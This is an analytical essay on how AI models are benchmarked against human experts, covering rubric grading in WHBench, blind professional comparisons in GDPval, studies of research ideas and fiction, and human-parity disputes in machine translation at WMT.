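In *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), four to six clinicians independently answered each of 47 questions about women's health, producing about 210 answers. These averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500, so the experts would lose points under a detailed rubric. The researchers gave the experts' answers to an automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as references for judging 22 models. They did not score these answers, so there is no human score to compare with the best model's 72.1%.

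The rubric has 23 criteria. An answer gains points for each criterion it passes and loses points for each one it fails, so totals can range from −58 to 92. The researchers convert the total to a percentage and call an answer "correct" if it scores at least 80%. The grader fails an answer on any criterion the answer doesn't clearly and explicitly meet, so leaving something out usually loses as many points as getting it wrong.

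Consider a short answer that passes every criterion on accuracy, safety and communication but leaves out several things the rubric asks for:

| What the answer leaves out | Points for passing | Points lost for failing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything under completeness (four criteria, including follow-up and patient-specific factors) | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| The patient's social circumstances | 3 | 2 | 5 |
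| A guideline or other citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The answer scores 61 points, 31 below the maximum. On the percentage scale this is (61 + 58) ÷ 150, or 79.3%, so the answer counts as only "partially correct". A real 94-word answer would probably leave out more, such as when to see a specialist or how certain the evidence is. Scores this close to the cutoff also depend on the grader. When GPT-5.4 also graded the models' answers, the two graders gave the same label ("correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect") only 51.6% of the time.

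The models also had better instructions. Their prompt told them to include doses and thresholds, cite guidelines, state how certain they were and flag urgent conditions, which all earn points under the rubric. The paper describes no such instructions for the experts. For a fair baseline, the researchers would need to give experts and models the same instructions, including how long an answer should be.

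Models also lose points for omissions. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests models on tasks in electronic health records and analyzes why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed. When they failed at clinical reasoning, the models usually identified the right general area but omitted something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They rarely reached a wrong conclusion. A low score on such a rubric can therefore mean that an answer is incomplete, even when its main advice is sound.

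Short answers do even worse under some rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases and gives no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10. A 94-word answer would have to meet about one criterion every nine words to get any credit.

A short answer can be good medical practice. A doctor who asks a colleague about a dose already knows the basics, can ask a follow-up question, and will find the one important warning faster in 94 words than in 500. OpenAI similarly explains its length adjustment by noting that needlessly long responses can be less useful to clinicians and other users.

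Many of the WHBench questions resemble ones that patients ask, and patients may need more detail because they may not know that a treatment requires follow-up tests or that there are alternatives. Whether an omission is a fault therefore depends on the reader. Rubric writers could deduct points only for omissions that would matter to the intended reader and treat other details as optional. They could also have several clinicians answer the question first. If most of the clinicians leave out a detail, the rubric writers would have to justify requiring it.

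### Experts who did not build the benchmark

Even a well-designed rubric can favor experts who helped write it, as EuroExec's experts did. They also chose questions they knew how to answer, and another specialist in the same field might have known less about those problems. Their score therefore shows what a well-prepared person can achieve, and an outside expert would probably score lower.

The two roles can overlap in less obvious ways. Dandi Fertility, a healthcare company, supplied patterns from real patient cases for the WHBench questions, and its nurses wrote some of the expert answers. If the researchers had scored those answers, the nurses might have had an advantage on questions based on their employer's cases.

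The 405 questions in *SciPredict* ask for the results of experiments published after March 2025. Scientists who had no part in building the benchmark answered about 20% correctly, while the 15 models ranged from 14% to 26%. The scientists' score is a better estimate of how other specialists would do than a score from the question writers would be.

The figure is weaker evidence about open-ended answers, because only 32% of the questions ask for a free-form response. Another 28% ask for a number, and 40% are multiple-choice with three or four options. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would give an overall score of 10% to 13%, so the scores of both the experts and the weakest models are closer to guessing than they appear.

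For each free-form question, experts wrote one to ten rubric items, and Gemini 3 Pro judged each answer right or wrong. Repeating the grading with GPT-5.2 made no statistically significant difference. This grading is probably fairer than the WHBench rubric to experts who write short answers, because the outcome of the experiment is known and a short prediction can be entirely right. Most medical advice can't be checked against a known outcome.

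The experts were also better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Both rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered infeasible to about 80% on those they considered most feasible, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% regardless of their ratings. The experts' predictions would therefore be more useful to a laboratory deciding which experiments to skip, even though some models had higher average accuracy. Studies of medical advice could collect similar ratings by asking physicians and models how confident they are in each reply.

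Baselines from the people who built a benchmark are still useful for showing that a high score is possible. EuroExec's experts solved nearly all of their questions, so the models have clear room to improve. The 20% expert score in SciPredict doesn't show how much higher a score could go, because the other 80% may include some results that a better scientist could have predicted and others that nobody could have known without running the experiment. A benchmark could report both baselines, using its builders' answers to estimate what is achievable and outside specialists' answers to estimate how well experts usually do.

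## Blind comparisons between experts' work and models' work

In a blind comparison, scorers choose between a person's work and a model's without knowing which is which. Nobody has to decide in advance what a good answer contains, so the method suits work such as slide decks and short stories, whose quality is hard to break down into separate criteria.

### How GDPval compares models with professionals

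OpenAI built *GDPval* in 2025 to compare models with professionals on everyday computer-based work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and order clerks. OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation, and the published results cover these.

The professionals who supplied the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task came from the professional's own work and consisted of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, called the deliverable. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a printable guide to handling reservations. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, and its author revised it between reviews.

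The professionals reported that the tasks took them seven hours on average. Half of the public tasks took five hours or less, and the longest took 100 hours.

Seven models then did each public task three times. To score the work, OpenAI recruited additional professionals from the same occupations and gave them the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables. The scorers ranked the deliverables and explained their choices in writing. Three scorers judged each attempt, so each model received nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours of professional time.

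Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. The original paper described this as just over half of the tasks, but the ICLR 2026 version corrects this to just under half. The margin of error is wider than it would be for 1,980 independent comparisons, because all nine comparisons on a task involve the same human deliverable. If a model's rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the 95% margin is about 5 points, which gives a range of about 42% to 53%.

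OpenAI also asked other professionals to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost their comparisons. They considered about 29% unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original scorer and preferred GPT-5's work. The remaining 48% or so were usable but weaker than the professional's. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use. The paper describes no such check of the human deliverables that lost, so it gives no human figure to compare with the 18%.

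### How far the scorers agreed

*GDPval* reports 71% agreement between human scorers. It codes a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and defines agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scorers' values. Agreement is therefore 0 when two scorers prefer opposite deliverables and 0.5 when only one of them calls a tie.

Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time, so the scorers' 71% agreement is 42% of the way from coin flips to perfect agreement. That 42% is too high, because scorers can agree often about a weak model just by usually preferring the human's work. GPT-4o won or tied only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two scorers who each randomly picked the human's work 87.5% of the time would agree on 78% of them. For the five models whose rates appear in the paper's text, this kind of chance agreement averages about 59% if ties are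 ignored, which puts 71% only about 30% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Disagreement among scorers also pulls win rates toward 50%. Suppose one deliverable in each pair is better, and every scorer has the same chance of identifying it. Agreement of 71% then implies that each scorer is right about 82% of the time. A model that did better work on 20% of tasks would win 31% of comparisons, and a model that did better work on every task would win only 82%. Taking the majority choice of three scorers would raise that 82% to about 92% if their mistakes are independent. Scorers probably agree more when one deliverable is much better, so the effect should be strongest when the two are close.

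OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the human scorers 66% of the time. Humans agreed with each other 71% of the time, so the gap is about a quarter of their margin over chance, though the paper describes it as only 5 points. The grader agreed less with humans on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favor their own output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, partly because it had no internet access. OpenAI still recommends human scorers.

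### Why 50% is not parity

As noted earlier, a model can have a win-or-tie rate of 50% while losing more often than it wins. The rate that would show equal quality depends on t, the share of comparisons that end in a tie. If the model and the professionals are equally good, they split the remaining comparisons evenly, so the model wins (1 − t)/2 of them. Its win-or-tie rate is then

(1 − t)/2 + t = 50% + t/2

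The table shows what this means for a model that has just passed 50%.

| Tie rate | Win-or-tie rate at equal quality | Wins and losses of a model at 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 52% wins, 48% losses |
| 10% | 55% | 42% wins, 48% losses |
| 20% | 60% | 32% wins, 48% losses |
| 30% | 65% | 22% wins, 48% losses |

With a tie rate of 20%, the professionals win or tie against this model in 68% of comparisons and the model wins or ties in 52%, so each matches or beats the other most of the time.

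The mistake is common. OpenAI's conference poster for *GDPval* calls 50% the "parity line", and Towards AI's *GPT-5.2 Arrives with a Breakthrough on GDPVal and long context* describes a later model as passing the "key 50% win rate". Counting each tie as half a win avoids the problem, because work of equal quality then always gets 50%. It also makes studies easier to compare, since scorers who call more ties would otherwise produce higher rates.

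A figure labeled a "win rate" can also include ties. In its cost estimates, *GDPval* defines the win rate as how often scorers rated the model's work better, and gives GPT-5 39.0%. Towards AI reports that the same model won or tied 38.8% of the time, so the 39.0% probably includes ties.

### Results since 2025

Models have improved quickly on these tasks. GPT-5.2 reached a win-or-tie rate of 70.9% in December 2025, and its more expensive Pro version reached 74.1%. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 said the result came from expert human judges. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports the most recent rates.

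| Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Ties are unlikely to explain why these rates are so far above 50%. For GPT-5.5 to be only as good as the professionals, about 70% of its comparisons would have to be ties. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 35% would have to be ties, which is less implausible.

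The announcement doesn't state whether people or an automated grader made the judgments. This matters most for the ranking of the models. If OpenAI used a grader based on one of its own models, a small bias toward familiar work could account for GPT-5.5's 4.6-point lead over Claude, but explaining the lead over the professionals would take a much larger bias.

Developers can also train models for this kind of work. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 artificial professional tasks and trained three small models on another model's solutions. One model's score rose from 879 to 1,565 points on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Such training may make models better at real work, or it may mainly teach them to do well on requests written in this style.

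GDPval-AA has largely replaced the comparison with professionals in OpenAI's announcements. *GPT-5.6* (2026), from July, reports GDPval-AA scores but no win-or-tie rate, and the evaluation tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, include neither. GDPval-AA scores are Elo ratings, which were developed for chess and turn the results of many pairings into one number per player. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)). GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,494, so Sol's expected score against GPT-5.5 is about 81%.

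An Elo rating shows how models compare with one another, but it shows how they compare with professionals only if the professionals' work is also in the pool. Ratings from different versions of the test can't be compared. For example, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 1,890 in early June, while OpenAI's July table, which uses version 2, gives it 1,600.

The move away from professionals may be partly because scores on the original measure are nearing their maximum. OpenAI argued that a win rate has no upper limit, because researchers can replace the human deliverables with work by increasingly strong models. This would keep the benchmark useful for ranking models but remove its human baseline.

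### One professional and one request per task

Each task in GDPval has only one human deliverable, so a win shows that the model did better than one professional, whose work on that task may have been unusually good or bad. Much of this variation averages out over 220 tasks, but the comparison still can't show whether the model beats most people in an occupation or only the weaker ones.

The professional also wrote the request, which gives the human side the same kind of advantage as in EuroExec. To measure this advantage directly, a study could have a second professional, who hadn't written the request, complete each task, and have scorers compare the result blind with the deliverable from the request's author. The second professionals' win-or-tie rate would be the figure for a model to match. If they won or tied only 45% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would already be slightly above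 their level. This would also remove the problem with ties, provided that scorers call ties about equally often in both sets of comparisons.

The tools the professional used can matter as much as who the professional was. *Joules-to-GDP* compared the model GLM 5.2's work on the 220 public tasks with work by experts without AI and work by different experts using Claude. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts about half as often as it did the unassisted ones, and the assisted experts also took about 23% less time. For an employer whose staff already use AI, the assisted experts are the more relevant baseline, though not a purely human one.

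That result depends on an automated grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Human experts checked 32 of its judgments of GLM 5.2 and agreed with 23 of them, or 72%. With so few checks, the true agreement rate could be from about 55% to 84%. Automated graders may also give higher scores to work that a language model helped write, which would exaggerate the assisted experts' advantage.

GDPval's requests are also unusually complete. They contain everything needed for the task, and scorers rated 89% of them as well specified. Real clients often leave out something important, which a professional has to notice and ask about. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on requests cut to 42% of their original length, which left out details such as where to find data or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Professionals might also do worse with such requests, but they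 could normally ask the client. Models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

The comparisons were not fully blind. OpenAI removed model names from file names but left the contents alone, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. If scorers recognized the model in 10% of comparisons and always chose the human's work in those, a model that would otherwise win half the time would win only 45%. Scorers who admire AI would shift the result the other way. Researchers could rewrite all the deliverables in a uniform style, but style is part of what clients pay for in professional work, and Claude Opus 4.1 owed much of its success to good formatting and slide layout.

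### Literature answers, research ideas and fiction

Other studies have used blind judging for work that is harder to specify than an office task. In *OpenScholar*, released in November 2024, 16 scorers compared models' answers to scientific questions with 108 answers written by experts. They preferred the small OpenScholar model's answers to the experts' answers 51% of the time. The version built on GPT-4o won 70% of the time, while GPT-4o without OpenScholar's literature search won 32% of the time.

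These figures count only preferences for the model, so ties can't inflate them. A model that wins 51% of comparisons is slightly ahead if there are no ties, and further ahead if there are. OpenScholar succeeded mainly because its answers covered more of the literature in more detail. An expert with an hour can't read as many papers as a search system can process, so the result reflects the time limit as well as the experts' knowledge.

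*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared proposals for research on language models. Forty-nine researchers wrote one proposal each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated others on the same topics. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide its source, and 79 researchers then reviewed the proposals blind. Twenty-four people both wrote and reviewed, but none reviewed their own proposal.

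The reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 on several criteria instead of choosing between pairs. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the humans' 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility. The study is a weak test of the best human ideas because most of the writers thought of their idea during the study, and researchers may keep their most promising ideas for themselves. The reviewers agreed on which proposals were among the best and which were among the worst only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

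Because an idea that sounds original can still fail in practice, Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned ideas from the first study to 43 researchers in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out one idea and writing a short paper about it. Fifty-eight reviewers then judged the papers blind. After execution, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

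The same problem could affect GDPval. Its scorers judge a legal memo or a production schedule by reading it, and some mistakes show up only when a court rejects the argument or the factory runs out of parts. The follow-up on research ideas was possible because a project takes only weeks. For most professional work, an easier check would be to have a second professional use the deliverable for the next step of the job and report what went wrong.

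Fiction has no such test, so the result of a comparison depends heavily on who the readers are. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with graduate training in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Models did the same. Twenty-eight readers with the same kind of training as the writers and 131 ordinary readers then compared the passages blind.

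When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference and lower numbers favor the human. Ordinary readers had mixed opinions. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the trained readers preferred its passages instead, with odds ratios of 1.87 for writing quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. The researchers attribute much of the change to the fine-tuned model dropping habits typical of chatbots, such as clichés.

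Whether a claim about how expert readers judge AI fiction is true could depend on how the model was trained. The task also favors a model trained on everything an author wrote. Imitating another author's style for 450 words is a narrow part of a novelist's job, and the study doesn't show that the model could write a good original novel.

An earlier study of fiction, *Art or Artifice?* (2023), used criteria instead of comparisons. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 10 creative writers to judge 12 stories by professionals and 36 by language models, using 14 yes-or-no tests of qualities such as originality and character development. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the professionals' stories. These models were much weaker than those of 2025, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

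### Choosing between comparison and scoring

Comparisons detect small differences better than scores do. Two letters of complaint might both deserve a 2 for tone on a three-point scale, even though every reader would prefer the same one. A direct choice between them picks up that difference. It also cancels out each grader's severity, as explained in the discussion of measurement theory.

A comparison alone doesn't show whether either piece of work is good. One way to find out is to ask scorers whether they would use the work, as OpenAI did when it checked GPT-5's losses. Asking this about every deliverable, human and model alike, would make the comparison a rough baseline as well.

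Comparisons also don't measure how much better one piece of work is than another. Suppose a model writes ten letters that each score 1.6 out of 2. An adviser's letters score 1.7 on nine tasks and 0.2 on the tenth, where she misread the law. The model loses nine of the ten comparisons, yet its average of 1.6 is higher than her 1.55. A client who could be seriously harmed by one bad letter might reasonably choose the model. A model could just as easily win most comparisons by a little but have a lower average than the adviser because it occasionally invents a contract clause.

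A single choice also combines different qualities, and each scorer decides how much weight to give them. According to an analysis of the scorers' written explanations in the ICLR version of *GDPval*, 2.2% of GPT-5's deliverables had factual errors, 5.1% had broken formatting and 5.4% had missing content. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its layouts and correct such faults, its win rate rose by 5 points. That is a real improvement for a client, but distinguishing it from an improvement in legal or medical judgment requires scores on separate criteria as well as the win rate. In the study of research ideas, a single preference would have hidden that the model did better on novelty and worse on feasibility.

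Comparisons also take more of scorers' time. Scorers who mark by criterion can score the human work once, and later researchers can reuse the result if their scorers are equally strict. With comparisons, scorers have to reread the human work for every new model, which takes about 2,000 hours each time in GDPval. This gives developers a strong reason to switch to automated graders just when models become good enough to need expert judges.

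The two methods work well together. Scorers can first choose between the deliverables and then mark each one on a few criteria, as they did in EuroExec. Choosing first keeps the rubric from narrowing their attention, and the marks show whether the preferred deliverable was good. If marking every task costs too much, researchers could collect marks for a random sample of tasks and use only comparisons for the rest.

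## Human translations judged alongside machine translations

Machine translation has the longest record of blind comparisons between human and machine writing. Much of it comes from WMT, a yearly conference that began as a workshop in 2006. Research teams submit their systems' translations of the same texts, people score them, and the organizers often enter a professional's translation as if it came from another system. Translation is open-ended because a sentence can have many good translations. But a translation has to match the meaning of the source text, so scorers can check it for errors more strictly than they could check a short story.

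### The 2018 parity claim

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The researchers used the test set from WMT 2017. Bilingual crowd workers compared single English sentences with the Chinese and scored them from 0 to 100. The best system and the professionals both averaged roughly 69. The researchers counted the lack of a statistically significant difference as parity, which is weaker evidence than an equivalence test would give. The system also scored significantly higher than non-professional crowd workers who translated the same text, so the result depended on which humans the system was compared with.

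In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the claim of human parity by asking professional translators to choose between the human and the machine version or call a tie. Some judged adequacy (how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source), and others judged fluency (how well it reads as English). They saw either single sentences or whole documents, with about 200 judgments in each condition.

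| Quality judged | Text shown | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy | Whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The difference in adequacy between human and machine translations was not significant when scorers judged single sentences, which fits Microsoft's result. When they judged whole documents, they significantly preferred the human translations. Some errors are invisible in a single sentence. For example, if a system translates a company's name differently in the first and third paragraphs, each sentence looks fine on its own.

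With context, the human share rose by 11 percentage points on adequacy, which was enough to reverse the result even if most judgments stayed the same. This fits with a later paper by Ahrii Kim in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), whose title states that context "rarely changes judgments". The professionals preferred the human's fluency even in single sentences, so context wasn't the only factor.

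The machine's win-or-tie rate for the adequacy of whole documents was 48%, so here too a rate near 50% didn't mean parity.

Antonio Toral and colleagues re-examined the same claim in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018). Only about half of the Chinese texts were originally written in Chinese. The rest were English articles that had been translated into Chinese for the test, so the systems were translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the original language, which probably makes it easier for a machine to turn back into English. When Toral and colleagues used only texts first written in Chinese, the scorers ranked the human translations above Microsoft's.

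They also compared professional translators with non-experts as scorers. The professionals agreed with one another more and distinguished the human translations from the machine ones more clearly. A non-expert may accept a fluent sentence that gets a detail wrong, and each missed error makes the human and machine translations look closer in quality. Non-expert scoring can therefore produce apparent parity even when no scorer is biased toward the machine.

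Several of these critics then worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). They found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in Microsoft's. They advised using professional translators as scorers, showing them whole documents, asking about fluency as well as adequacy, and choosing texts first written in the source language. They also warned against heavily editing the human translation for fluency, which can introduce errors of meaning.

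The dispute recurred after WMT 2019, whose results suggested that machines had equaled or beaten people in three language pairs. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), Toral ran a new evaluation with more context and more proficient scorers. Only the claim of parity for English→German held up, so the better design didn't automatically favor humans.

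### Marking errors instead of giving an overall score

An overall score doesn't show whether the scorer noticed a particular mistake. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators evaluate translations using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework. The translators read each text in the context of its document, highlighted the errors and labeled each with a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula then converted these labels into a score, where lower is better. Most major errors added 5 points and most minor ones 1, while a minor punctuation error added 0.1 and a passage that didn't translate the source at all added 25. A paragraph with one major mistranslation, two minor awkward phrases and a missing comma would score 7.1.

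The researchers applied this to leading entries from WMT 2020. For English to German, the three human translations averaged 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 points, and the best of seven systems averaged 2.02. For Chinese to English, the two human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62, and the best system averaged 5.03.

WMT's original scorers, who gave overall ratings, had ranked two of the systems above one of the German human translations. They had ranked another human translation last of the ten entries, but it came third under MQM. Its translators had deliberately reworded the text as much as they could. Scorers who quickly compare wording may mistake such rewording for inaccuracy, even when a professional who has to identify specific errors might find none.

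### Human translations at recent conferences

Human translations kept their lead in MQM evaluations for only a few more years. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) compiled the ranks of human translations at WMT. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first in five of six language pairs. The exception was Chinese→English in 2023, where it came 12th of 16. The Hebrew→English winner was probably machine output that a person had corrected. In 2024, human translations came first in none of the three pairs. They ranked second of 15 for Japanese→Chinese and eighth of 15 for English→Spanish, and the two for English→German ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

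Relying on a single human translation as a baseline is risky. The two German translations were both human translations of the same texts, but five systems ranked above the first and seven above the second. A study that used only the second would have found two more systems better than the human baseline than a study that used only the first.

Kim and colleagues also found at least one marked error in 19% to 87% of the segments in the human translations, depending on the language pair. These shares are a weak indicator of how the human translations compared with machine translations. The English→Chinese translation of 2022 had errors in 86% of its segments and came first of 13, while the English→Spanish translation of 2024 had errors in only 19% and came eighth. The share depends on how strict the scorers are, how long the segments are and how many people check each one.

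WMT's official results cover more language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) placed human translations in the top cluster for 7 of 11 pairs. A top cluster is the leading group of entries that a significance test doesn't separate from one another. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) placed them there for 6 of 15. The language pairs and texts differed between the two years, so the drop doesn't measure how much the systems improved.

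For 2025, translation agencies produced the human translations from texts first written in the source language. Scorers saw the texts as documents. For most language pairs, they used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking errors as major or minor and then scoring each segment, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100. Two pairs used MQM, whose scores WMT reports as negative numbers so that higher is better under both methods.

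| Language pair | Scorers | Human translation | Best system | Systems scoring above the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English→Icelandic | Professional translators | 87.5 | 77.6 | 0 |
| English→Estonian | Professional translators | 83.1 | 78.8 | 0 |
| English→Japanese | Translators and linguists | 89.2 | 85.8 | 0 |
| English→Egyptian Arabic | Bilingual crowd | 78.5 | 77.0 | 0 |
| Japanese→Chinese (MQM) | Professional translators | −3.5 | −4.4 | 0 |
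| English→Korean (MQM) | Professional translators | −1.9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| English→Maasai | Bilingual crowd | 9.6 | 9.8 | 1 |
| English→Bhojpuri | Bilingual crowd | 92.6 | 94.9 | 1 |
| English→Czech | University annotators | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3 |
| Czech→Ukrainian | University annotators | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4 |
| English→Serbian | Bilingual crowd | 88.7 | 94.2 | 5 |
| English→Ukrainian | Bilingual crowd | 87.3 | 90.3 | 6 |
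| Czech→German | University annotators | 82.8 | 90.7 | 8 |
| English→Russian | Bilingual crowd | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9 |
| English→Chinese | Translators and linguists | 82.1 | 88.4 | 10 |

A system can beat the human translation and still translate badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first for Maasai, a language of Kenya, with 9.8 out of 100, but the WMT organizers call translations into Maasai largely unusable. The human translation scored 9.6, so either the translator did very poor work or the scorers judged it unusually. The scorers also agreed with one another less than for any other language pair where WMT could calculate agreement, with a correlation of 0.17.

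Some of the systems' wins came despite disadvantages. For news, speech and social media, the organizers picked texts that a model predicted would be hard for machines to translate, though they say this also made good human translations harder to obtain. For the Czech speech recordings, the human translators worked from transcripts that people had corrected, while the systems got the raw automatic transcripts and the videos. Systems still beat the human translation in both language pairs with a Czech source.

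### Whether the translators or the scorers explain a low rank

A human translation may rank tenth because the systems are excellent, the translator did poor work, or the scorers missed what was good about it. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge all three possibilities. They note that the professional translations may contain errors and don't get the editing that a published novel or a sworn legal translation would. Quality may also vary between languages, because different sponsors paid for different language pairs and used different agencies. The organizers add that low ranks could reflect the scorers' preferences in style or vocabulary.

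The table suggests that the results depend on who does the scoring. The human translation reached the top cluster in five of the six language pairs scored by professional translators or linguists with experience of judging translations, but in only one of the nine scored by the bilingual crowd or the university annotators. This difference is expected from the 2018 studies, but the groups also judged different languages. Systems are probably weaker in Icelandic and Estonian than in German or Russian, which could explain part of the difference.

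Scorer expertise doesn't fully explain how human translations rank against machine translations. Microsoft supplied the same kind of scorers for Japanese and Chinese, but they ranked the human translation first in Japanese and below ten systems in Chinese. The difference must come from the translations, the systems or the individual scorers. Agreement among the scorers was low, with correlations of 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese.

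Part of the Serbian result changed when a machine translation researcher with experience in human translation re-annotated 40 documents in nine versions. The original scorers had marked correct passages as errors and overlooked words that don't exist. They also penalized some systems heavily for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. They marked 19.2% of the words in the human translation as errors, while the researcher marked 7.8%.

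| English→Serbian, 40 documents | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.3 | 87.4 |
| Human translation | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8 | 82.8 |
| Online-B (a translation service) | 84.0 | 70.7 |
| Claude 4 | 85.9 | 63.2 |

In the full official ranking, all four of these systems were above the human translation. After the re-annotation, only Gemini was, by half a point. The same scorers had judged every version, so their general strictness affected all versions equally, but their failure to notice errors favored the versions with the most errors to miss. One person's annotations of 40 documents can't settle the ranking either, though they show how much it can change with a different scorer. This matters most for Czech→German and English→Czech, for which the findings list only one annotator each.

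The researcher also highlighted passages that were translated exceptionally well, which ordinary error annotation doesn't reward. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 3.6% in Gemini's. GemTrans, a system in the middle of the official ranking, had the highest share, 5.7%, but also made many grammatical errors. A method that only subtracts points for errors favors a safe, literal translation over one that takes risks, even if the literal one loses the author's voice. The organizers suspect this is one reason literary texts got the highest scores of any kind of text in 2025.

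Automated graders do not reliably identify bad human translations. Kocmi and colleagues had two language models score the human translations, and the Russian and Icelandic ones got the lowest averages. Human judges agreed about the Russian translation, ranking it below nine machine translation systems. But they ranked the Icelandic one first, almost ten points ahead of the best system. One of the two models had scored the Icelandic translation 15 points lower than the other model did, probably because its developer had not optimized it for Icelandic.

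### Corrected machine output as the human entry

For its 2026 round, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to post-edit, or correct a machine translation, instead of translating from scratch. It planned to have no human translation for many language pairs. Scorers would compare several translations of the same text at once, a method that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes.

Post-editing machine output may well produce better translations, but the results are no longer a purely human baseline. If a post-edited entry beats every system, unaided translators might still do worse than most of the systems. If it only ties with the best system, the translator may have found little to correct.

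*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim et al., 2026) presents an automated grader that works without a reference translation and reports its early ranking of the 2026 entries. Post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3, better than any system, while human translations made from scratch averaged 13.3. The grader may be giving higher scores to more polished work, or to text that stays close to the structure of the source, as machine translations usually do. The researchers say that only human judgments can distinguish between these explanations. Until those are available, the ranking is weak evidence that unaided translators have fallen behind.

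Some of the 2026 references involved almost no human writing. For *In the Blind* (2026), Diptesh Kanojia and colleagues used automatic quality metrics to choose the best available translation of each document. Models wrote 99% of the selected translations, and the other 1% were post-edited. These texts can still serve as references for grading other systems, but outscoring them doesn't show that a system translates better than humans.

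## Expert answers used as the standard for grading

Blind comparisons need new human judgments for every new model. Grading against a reference answer avoids most of that work, because an expert writes the answer once and an automated grader can compare every later model's answer with it. The method suits law and finance, where experts' time is expensive.

### How a reference enters the grading

The simplest approach is to show the grader the whole reference. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses 81 practice cases for the German state law exam, with sample solutions that average 7,080 words. Three automated graders compare a model's legal opinion with the sample solution and score it from 0 to 100, and the median is the final score. To check the scale, the researchers submitted the sample solutions for grading, and these scored 100. Solutions to the wrong case scored 0 despite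 their similar legal style, so the graders were responding to content.

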